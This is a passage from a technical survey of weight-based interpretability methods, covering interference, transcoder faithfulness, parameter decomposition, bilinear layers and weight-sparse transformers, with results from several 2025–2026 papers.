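Even the smallest of these selections has 17 times as many weights as the original model, and keeping only 1% did serious damage. Of the sampled weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many had a tiny effect. Judging by the sample, the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6%, or about 45 million weights, provide 99%.

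The researchers concluded that removing interference would not be enough to make the model readable, and doubted that any other way of scoring the same weights would do much better. They suspected the remaining problem was the choice of parts. With different parts, for example, rules about thousands of separate tokens might become a few simple rules about languages or parts of speech.

### Whether interference can be ignored

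Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when they ask whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it is trying to do what people intend. Interference weights don't reduce the loss, and training would tend to remove them if the network had enough dimensions, so they are unlikely to be part of a strategy the model has learned. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced by this argument, but they suspect that whether whole models can be understood from their weights may depend on whether it is correct.

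The argument doesn't cover every kind of safety. According to one hypothesis, interference is a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. An attacker could look for a French text in which nothing else suppresses "Dear", and the accidental weight of 3 would then matter.

Averages over sampled text can also miss rare mechanisms, which is why ARC objects to sampling. Filtering by effectiveness could discard such a mechanism along with the interference, even if training had favoured it and it did something dangerous.

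Researchers also disagree about whether overlap is noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap between two features as harmful, because it can make one feature seem active when only the other is. But Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can help when features tend to occur together. For example, two features that always have the same value f can both be stored in one dimension with a weight of 0.71. The dimension then holds 1.41f, and multiplying by 0.71 again returns f for each feature. Half of each reading comes from the other feature, so removing the connection between them would halve both readings.

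Prieto and colleagues found the same effect in networks that compressed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The months formed a circle, and seasonal words were near the months they occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". These arrangements were more common when the networks had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because they are related.

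The connection from "December" to "Christmas" is real by the loss test, but it would become harmful on texts that mention December and never Christmas. Whether a weight counts as interference can therefore depend on the data as well as the network.

### Transcoders that describe a different mechanism

Virtual weights between features are informative only if the model uses those features. A transcoder learns to match an MLP layer's output, but it can compute that output by a different method than the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a network that calculates the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Transcoders normally recovered these units. But when one input, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognized this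 input and produced the whole answer.

The original network has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because training penalizes active features, and this one feature could replace three. Olah largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives. The derivatives differ because each output in the real network depends only on its own input, while the special feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, since superposition blurs their derivatives.

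The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a network's computation. The researchers built a two-layer network that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output of this network without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The training penalty does little to discourage this, because it increases by almost nothing when an already active feature writes to another layer.

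The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers at every layer. One commenter suggested testing the toy example on inputs other than the 16 used in training, where a lookup table should give different answers from the original network.

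Other transcoder features may be accurate but add little beyond what the layer's individual neurons already show. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that read and wrote nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These "neuron features" typically accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers, and for 83% in those of the largest Gemma 3 model. In one Gemma 3 model, the transcoder's derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those of the real layer. Using the neuron features alone also gave 0.3, while using all the other features gave 0.05.

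The remaining features were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts, and at nearly every size, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 possible neuron features if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

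Transcoders did have some advantages over neurons. In a search for 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while single neurons did so in almost none. Gemma 3 represented "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, and transcoder features gave a cleaner signal by combining neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations.

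## Decomposing trained weights into parts that act separately

A transcoder is a separate network with its own weights, so it can match the original network's output while computing it differently. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into pieces that add up to them. Researchers look for a split in which, for any one input, all but a few pieces can be removed without changing the output. The remaining pieces are candidates for the mechanisms the network uses on that input.

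### More pieces than channels

In the later versions of the method, each piece is a subcomponent, a matrix of the form uvᵀ. Given an input x, it adds u multiplied by the dot product v·x to the output, so it reads along v and writes along u. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into a sum of such pieces, but there are infinitely many other ways to split it, some with more pieces than the matrix has channels.

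For example, a matrix might write the features French, code and sport into a two-dimensional residual stream. Its columns are the feature directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Singular value decomposition gives two channels, each with a strength of 1.22. The channels can write along the first and second dimensions, but any other pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well. If they write along those two dimensions, a text about code uses both channels. Splitting the matrix into its columns instead gives three subcomponents, and a text with one feature uses only one of them. The other two are multiplied by zero, so removing either or both does not change the output.

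Singular value decomposition is applied to each matrix separately, so a channel can have a large singular value even if later layers cancel its output or don't use it. Parameter decomposition takes the later layers into account because it evaluates a subcomponent by how weakening or removing it changes the network's final output.

### From attributions to random masks

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. They wanted components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and include as few as possible that are necessary for any one input. Adding up to the weights isn't enough, because a list of all the network's neurons would also do that. Each component was a full set of weights for the whole network, since a single mechanism might involve several layers.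 Training repeated these steps:

1. Run the network on an input, and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up the k components with the highest estimates, and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components so that the new output is closer to the original one, their sum is closer to the original weights, and the active components have fewer strong channels.

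This method worked on three toy networks, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three problems with it. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose k, the number of components used for each input, in advance, although they rarely know how many mechanisms an input uses. Gradients can also be a poor guide to a component's importance. For example, if an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its scores has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing a component could still redirect the head's attention completely.

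The stochastic version therefore uses rank-one subcomponents, each within a single matrix, and replaces the gradients with a direct test. A small trained function gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for the current input. Training weakens the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and checks whether the output stays the same. It also penalizes high importances, so a subcomponent receives a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

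Bushnaq and colleagues tested both versions on a network that stores five features in two dimensions. The attribution-based version found the right directions, but its components were about 10% too small. The stochastic version got the sizes right to within about 1%. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which passes on both dimensions unchanged, into the middle of the network, the stochastic version correctly found two subcomponents there, while the attribution-based version failed. Minimizing only the number of active pieces might favor five pieces, one for each feature. But if five similar pieces had to add up to the identity matrix, each would pass on only 40% of its feature's signal.

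The two versions gave different results for another toy network, which approximates 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. The attribution-based version also split the matrix leading out of them into 100 pieces, but the stochastic version split it into 50 subcomponents that always act together, which amounts to one large mechanism. The difference shows that a decomposition can look convincing and be wrong, even for a toy network. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a bad choice of k. Their explanation is plausible because the newer pieces match the network's weights better, but they hadn't been sure of the right answer beforehand.

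### Masks chosen to do the most damage

Random weakening is a lenient test when there are many subcomponents. Suppose 100 of them have an importance of zero, and half of these raise a score by 0.1 while the other half lower it by 0.1, so that together they cancel out. Weakening each by a random amount typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower it shifts it by 5. When the researchers applied the stochastic version to language models, they found that such selections could make the predictions worse than random ones.

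*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, in which a second optimizer searches for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents. The importances come from a causal importance function, a transformer that receives the original model's activations at every matrix. For each position in the text, it outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. The subcomponent's mask, the factor that multiplies it, is then

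m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask has to be 1 and the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The model should make nearly the same predictions whatever the values of r.

This requirement is stricter than being able to remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If two subcomponents always cancel, like the pair of interference weights that push an output by +3 and −3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both must count as important. Arora and colleagues' method for ranking weights could discard such a pair. That is reasonable when the goal is to find a small network that works, but parameter decomposition aims to combine explanations of many inputs into one explanation of the model.

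Without the stricter test, a decomposition could reproduce the model's outputs yet reveal nothing about how the model works. For every text in the training data, someone could invent a component that produces the model's output for that text, give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and add one more component to make the sum equal the original weights. Using only the important component would reproduce each output perfectly, but the components would be a lookup table. The stricter test rules this out because switching on components invented for other texts would ruin the output. If a decomposition passes, the subcomponents needed for one text can be combined with those needed for another, and the model will still give nearly the right output for both.

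Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function together to reduce a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions when r takes the most damaging values the optimizer can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when r is random |
| Importance minimality | High importances, through the sum of g^p over all subcomponents |
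| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
| Weight difference | The squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty increasingly resembles a count of the active subcomponents. Any part of a matrix that the subcomponents leave out becomes an extra component with an importance of zero, so it has to pass the same tests as the subcomponents.

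The frequency term is there because even a rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. It multiplies each subcomponent's total importance N by log2(1 + N). A subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 positions gets a penalty of 1,000 × log2(1,001), or about 9,970. Two subcomponents that are each fully important at 500 positions get a lower total penalty, about 8,970, which favors splitting the jobs. Some subcomponents still seemed to do one job when their reading was positive and another when it was negative.

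### What survived in a small language model

The researchers decomposed a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use by the end of training. That is fewer than the number of components singular value decomposition could produce from the same matrices, which is up to 18,432. On average, about 205 subcomponents were active at each position, 92 of them in the last layer.

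The table shows how well the model predicted new text with different subcomponents. For comparison, the last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
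| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.84 is equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training compute. Removing every subcomponent with zero importance is worse than applying random masks, which leave these subcomponents at half strength on average. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore still do something useful as a group.

The results were much worse when an adversary searched for damaging masks. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence below 11. Removing only "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore make the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

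### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, then replaced all four MLP layers at once with each decomposition in turn. With a similar number of active pieces, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This held for three ways of counting pieces. The counting method matters because a cross-layer transcoder feature can write to several layers, while a subcomponent belongs to a single matrix.

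The comparison was slightly unfair to transcoders because they usually train to match each layer's output, while parameter decomposition trains on the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final predictions as well, parameter decomposition lost its advantage. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

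But the performance of these transcoders depended heavily on the kind of inputs they were trained on. Some were trained on each layer's normal input from the original model. When their inputs instead contained errors from earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors also performed badly on normal inputs, which suggests that they had learned to correct each other's errors as well as imitate the MLP layers. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by only 0.32 to 0.42 in either case.

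Subcomponents also resist feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into narrower ones. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

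The researchers compared how coherent subcomponents and ordinary transcoder features were by showing a language model several texts that activated a given subcomponent or feature and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as the features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### One behaviour in several attention heads

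To find out whether attention heads really share computations, the researchers broke the attention scores down into pairs of subcomponents. If a query subcomponent reads direction v and writes u, and a key subcomponent reads v′ and writes u′, the pair adds

(v·x)(u·u′)(v′·y)

to a head's score for tokens x and y. Here u and u′ are the parts that belong to that head, after a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Adding up all the pairs gives the head's full score.

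In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together contribute strongly to the attention scores for recent tokens in this head and several others. Both are important at nearly every position (97% for the query and 99.8% for the key). When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no noticeable effect on the average attention pattern. These results are much better evidence of a shared computation than the fact that a subcomponent's weights are spread over several heads, because they show what the shared subcomponent does.

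The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at distances that differ between heads. One head therefore takes part in at least two behaviours, and each behaviour involves several heads, so neither would be easy to find by studying heads one at a time.

### Small circuits and a hand edit

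The strict test also changes how large an explanation must be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found that six were enough. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to "lost" by favouring a pronoun.

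These six subcomponents raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 in the original model to 0.895, which suggests that the small circuit leaves out parts of the model that favour other words. When an adversary could restore some of the missing subcomponents, it reduced the probability to less than 0.0005. Searching with an adversary from the start gave a set of 150 subcomponents, for which the probability never fell below 0.443 in the same test. The six subcomponents are a good summary of how the model favours "her", but they are far from a full account of why it gives the word a probability of 0.586. The researchers suspect that many circuits found by other methods have the same weakness.

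If a subcomponent does one job, editing it by hand should change that job. The researchers tested this on a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

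The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that learns small weight changes from examples. Trained on 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. Trained on 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this task because the model has a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit is useful evidence that they understood this subcomponent, but it doesn't show that hand editing is a better way to change a model.

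### Decomposing only what a task uses

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and the largest models have thousands of times as many weights as this one. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen texts. The method splits each weight matrix into a set of subcomponents and one large catch-all component for everything else. An adversary can weaken the catch-all on the chosen texts, so the subcomponents have to carry out the model's computation there. The catch-all stays at full strength on ordinary text.

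The ordinary text is necessary because a few prompts reveal little about what a subcomponent reads. For example, if every chosen input is a multiple of (1, 0), the reading directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) give the same results, but on an input of (0, 1) they give 0 and 5. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on the chosen prompts alone, removing the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted the model on other text.

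The first large target was CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. This decomposition used the same four-layer model as the full decomposition and about 7% as much compute. A version of the model made only from the resulting 1,638 subcomponents had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

They then studied a 12-layer transformer with 85 million weights outside the embeddings, targeting two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Some of the 248 subcomponents they found mattered for only one of the prompts. Removing these erased that prompt's completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

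Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write, adjusting for differences in strength. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions barely changed. Swapping is a harder test than removal because the training didn't reward it. They chose both pairs beforehand and tried no others, so they didn't select the result from many attempts. But short memorized phrases are easy to edit, and general knowledge may be much harder.

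### Using activations to choose between decompositions

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so they pair each subcomponent with a feature of the model's activations. A single encoder detects which features are present, and each feature switches its own subcomponent on or off. The features are trained to reconstruct the activations, and the active subcomponents to reproduce the weight matrix's output. Because the loss is computed on the matrix's own output, the training signal doesn't have to pass through the later layers.

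One comparison of activation-grounded and adversarial decomposition used one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion weights. In an odd-one-out test on Gemma-2-2B, activation-grounded subcomponents scored 0.62 and adversarial ones scored 0.20, the score expected from guessing. The adversarial subcomponents also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them (0.44 compared with 0.03).

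These results show that adversarial decomposition doesn't automatically work on larger models, at least with the settings Cao and colleagues used, but not that activation-grounded subcomponents are closer to the model's real mechanisms. The odd-one-out test measures whether a subcomponent responds to similar texts, and pairing it with a feature already encourages that. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the subcomponents add up to the original matrix and that the decomposition hold up when subcomponents are removed in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their results. Dropping them leaves less to prevent the lookup-table problem, and the general formula that remains includes transcoders as a special case.

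Cao and colleagues found subcomponents that matched known steps in the name-prediction circuit, which includes inhibition and mover heads, without training on the answers. This is stronger evidence than the scores, although the circuit was already familiar. Yan and colleagues published another approach, sparse weight decomposition, in August 2026. It represents weights sparsely to extract circuits, but Cao and colleagues consider its interpretability limited.

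| Version | Date | Largest network | What the researchers decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Early 2025 | Toy networks | The whole network |
| Stochastic | Mid-2025 | Toy networks with up to three MLP layers | The weight matrices |
| Adversarial | May 2026 | 67 million weights | 24 matrices |
| Targeted | July 2026 | 85 million weights outside the embeddings | Mechanisms for two prompts |
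| Activation-grounded | September 2026 | 8 billion weights | One matrix in the main comparison |

### Whether the parts are the network's mechanisms

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports only moderate agreement between decompositions of the same network from different random starts. If the network had one correct set of mechanisms, each run should find it. Matching each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run gave an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions the subcomponents read and 0.48 for the directions they write. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, although transcoders trained on the final predictions did slightly worse than the subcomponents.

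The researchers reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, so it matters more that each one describes the computation faithfully than that different runs agree. That may be true, but it weakens the claim that any one set of subcomponents is the set of mechanisms. Runs of the targeted version agreed better on the numpy and pandas prompts, especially about what the subcomponents read, so some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of decomposing everything at once.

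The failure after 160 adversarial steps is a more direct problem, but even a good decomposition can't be expected to be completely robust. In superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of interference that normally cancel. An adversary could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, and make a good decomposition fail. The evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch, so that it is harder to exploit accidents in any one text. The reported failures occurred despite this restriction.

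They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals people are likely to make in practice. This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it offers little assurance about combinations of removals nobody has tried. They also think much more robustness is achievable, partly because their search for damaging masks is still fairly basic.

Some of the complexity also moves from the subcomponents to the causal importance function. Going by its published dimensions, this function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A person can inspect what a subcomponent reads and writes, but a larger network that nobody has explained predicts when the subcomponent matters. The researchers can check these predictions by removing subcomponents, but that requires running the model.

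It is possible to know which subcomponents matter without knowing what they compute together. The researchers' diagrams for the princess prompt show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but they aren't enough to calculate the model's output. That would require a description of how the subcomponents combine in the nonlinear steps, which the researchers have only begun to study.

Redundancy could also hide a mechanism completely. Suppose either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the right answer, and using both adds nothing. The penalty on importance then favours marking only one as important. Weakening the other by any amount leaves the output unchanged, so the decomposition passes every test used in training, even though the original model uses both mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that this may be a greater danger in targeted decomposition, because the catch-all component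 can absorb the second mechanism.

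## Training networks whose weights are easier to read

All the methods described so far start with a finished network, and nothing in ordinary training makes its weights easy to follow. Researchers can instead change the architecture or the training to make the weights easier to read. Bilinear layers remove the switching units, so multiplying a layer's weights gives one description that holds for every input. Weight-sparse training keeps the usual layers but forces most of their weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to read.

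### From two matrices to one quadratic form

A gated neuron multiplies Swish(g·x) by r·x. A bilinear layer leaves out the Swish. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. If w_h and v_h are row h of each matrix, hidden unit h holds (w_h·x)(v_h·x). If a_h is the weight from that unit to some output y, then

y = Σ a_h (w_h·x)(v_h·x) = xᵀ(Σ a_h w_h v_hᵀ)x.

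The matrix in brackets has an entry for every pair of inputs, which multiplies x_i x_j. Each pair appears twice, once in each order, and only the total matters because x_i x_j = x_j x_i. Splitting the total equally between the two entries gives a symmetric matrix:

Q = ½ Σ a_h (w_h v_hᵀ + v_h w_hᵀ), with y = xᵀQx.

(This Q has nothing to do with an attention head's query matrix.) With 512 inputs, Q has 262,144 entries, too many to read one by one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, therefore split it into eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so if e_i are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ_i their eigenvalues,

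y = Σ λ_i (e_i·x)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. When the input resembles the pattern or its negative, the output rises if λ_i is positive and falls if λ_i is negative. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so each can be read separately.

Take a layer with two inputs and one hidden unit, where w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and the outgoing weight is 1. The output is x1x2, and Q has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5. Written out, this means

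x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

For inputs of 3 and 5, the square of half their sum minus the square of half their difference is 16 − 1 = 15. If either input is zero, the two terms cancel. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign can therefore indicate that the output depends on two things being present at once.

Swapping the entries of v changes neither matrix's histogram, but the layer then computes x1². Layers with quite different weights can also have the same Q. For example, suppose a layer has one hidden unit with w = v = (0.5, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 1, and another with w = v = (0.5, −0.5) and an outgoing weight of −1. This layer computes the right-hand side of the equation above, which is again x1x2. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their Q matrices agree for every output, so Q is already a standard form.

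Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x. Adding a constant input of 1 fixes this, because its products with the other inputs supply the missing linear terms.

### Eigenvectors for digits and for "not"

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer to recognize handwritten digits. They calculated Q for each digit's score and displayed its eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

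In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors had large weights on rarely active pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used these patterns to construct a mask by hand, without running the network. Adding the mask to images made the network misclassify them.

In a language model, the inputs and outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features on both sides. They describe one hand-picked example from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. An output feature that favours positive words becomes active when the input contains both negative sentiment and a negation such as "not". Its Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as the two-input example would suggest. Predictions based only on the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

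Two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most features in models with up to 335 million weights. But the correlation depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error barely changed. The weights give the exact interactions between features, but the features themselves have to come from a separate method, in this case the autoencoder.

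Perpendicular eigenvectors also represent features in superposition poorly. If a network stores features for French, code and sport 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and an output adds up their squared readings, then Q is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Every direction is therefore an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors don't identify the three features.

### The cost of bilinear layers, and what happens when they are stacked

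Performance is only slightly worse. The table shows the loss of a language model with about 30 million weights for three kinds of MLP layer.

| Comparison | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | Gated with Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Researchers can also convert an existing model. Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of βz, so it approaches z/2, which is linear, as β falls to zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β while training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on another 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same extra training without conversion.

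Each added layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so a three-layer network can contain products of up to eight inputs. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found that a three-layer network was much simpler than this suggests. It recognized house numbers with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network. In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the interactions by size, so these layers were nearly linear. The researchers could remove about 70% of the network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy.

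That simplicity was visible only when they analysed the layers together. Decomposing each matrix separately suggested that the network used between 83 and 229 dimensions at each stage. Taking the rest of the network into account reduced the estimate to between 2 and 13.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to attention by replacing the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. This lets them calculate the similarity of two networks from their weights. The score is 1 only if the networks' outputs are always proportional. In one test, they trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. They could not detect the change by comparing outputs on clean images, but they detected it with the weight-based score and traced it to the output for 9. Scores below 1 are harder to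 interpret because they amount to an average over random, normally distributed inputs, which look nothing like photographs.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed every weight to be nonzero at first, then lowered the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

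A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of dimensions of the residual stream. Sparsity also rules out many rotations of the residual stream, because they would make zero weights nonzero.

One component, a table that adds a score for every pair of current and next tokens, stays dense. It works much like the direct path through a transformer. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, comparable to the number of nonzero weights in some of the models. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

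To find the part of a model that does a particular job, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. They then pruned the model for each task:

1. Give each node an adjustable number. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream.
2. Keep the nodes whose number is positive, and freeze the rest at their average activation over ordinary text.
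3. Adjust the numbers to reduce both the error on the task and the count of nodes kept. The on-off step has no useful gradient, so use the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
4. Choose the number of nodes that just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between its nodes. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss on code. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and the model better at predicting code.

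### Nine connections that close a string

The smallest circuit the researchers describe in full has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quote, based on which kind opened it.

- **Two connections into neurons.** In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening double quote and another to an opening single quote. Each receives one connection from the residual stream.
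- **Two connections to a "quote" dimension.** Both neurons write to the same dimension, which becomes positive after either kind of quote.
- **Two connections to a "type" dimension.** Both also write to another dimension, which becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- **One connection to a key.** A later attention head's key reads the "quote" dimension. The head's query is constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quote.
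- **Two connections through a value.** The head's value reads the "type" dimension and copies it to the last position. A positive number there favours a closing double quote, and a negative one favours a single quote.

The four main components (two neurons, a key channel and a value channel) have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might find this circuit without knowing the task. That would be much harder for the circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers left out other components with 1,217 more.

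Understanding the bracket circuit let researchers predict mistakes in the full model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model started closing long nested lists with too few brackets.

Small circuits can still be misleading, because pruning can evidently produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which "is" should follow a man's name and "when" a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

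In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by producing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori attributes this to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their average values. This gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may be more reliable than Drori's.

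### Describing one weight at a time

Starting from the weights avoids the need to choose a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule could say when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers and put each through an automated test:

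1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions in the text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these positions to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side, and ask for a short Python function that picks them out. Collect 100 such functions.
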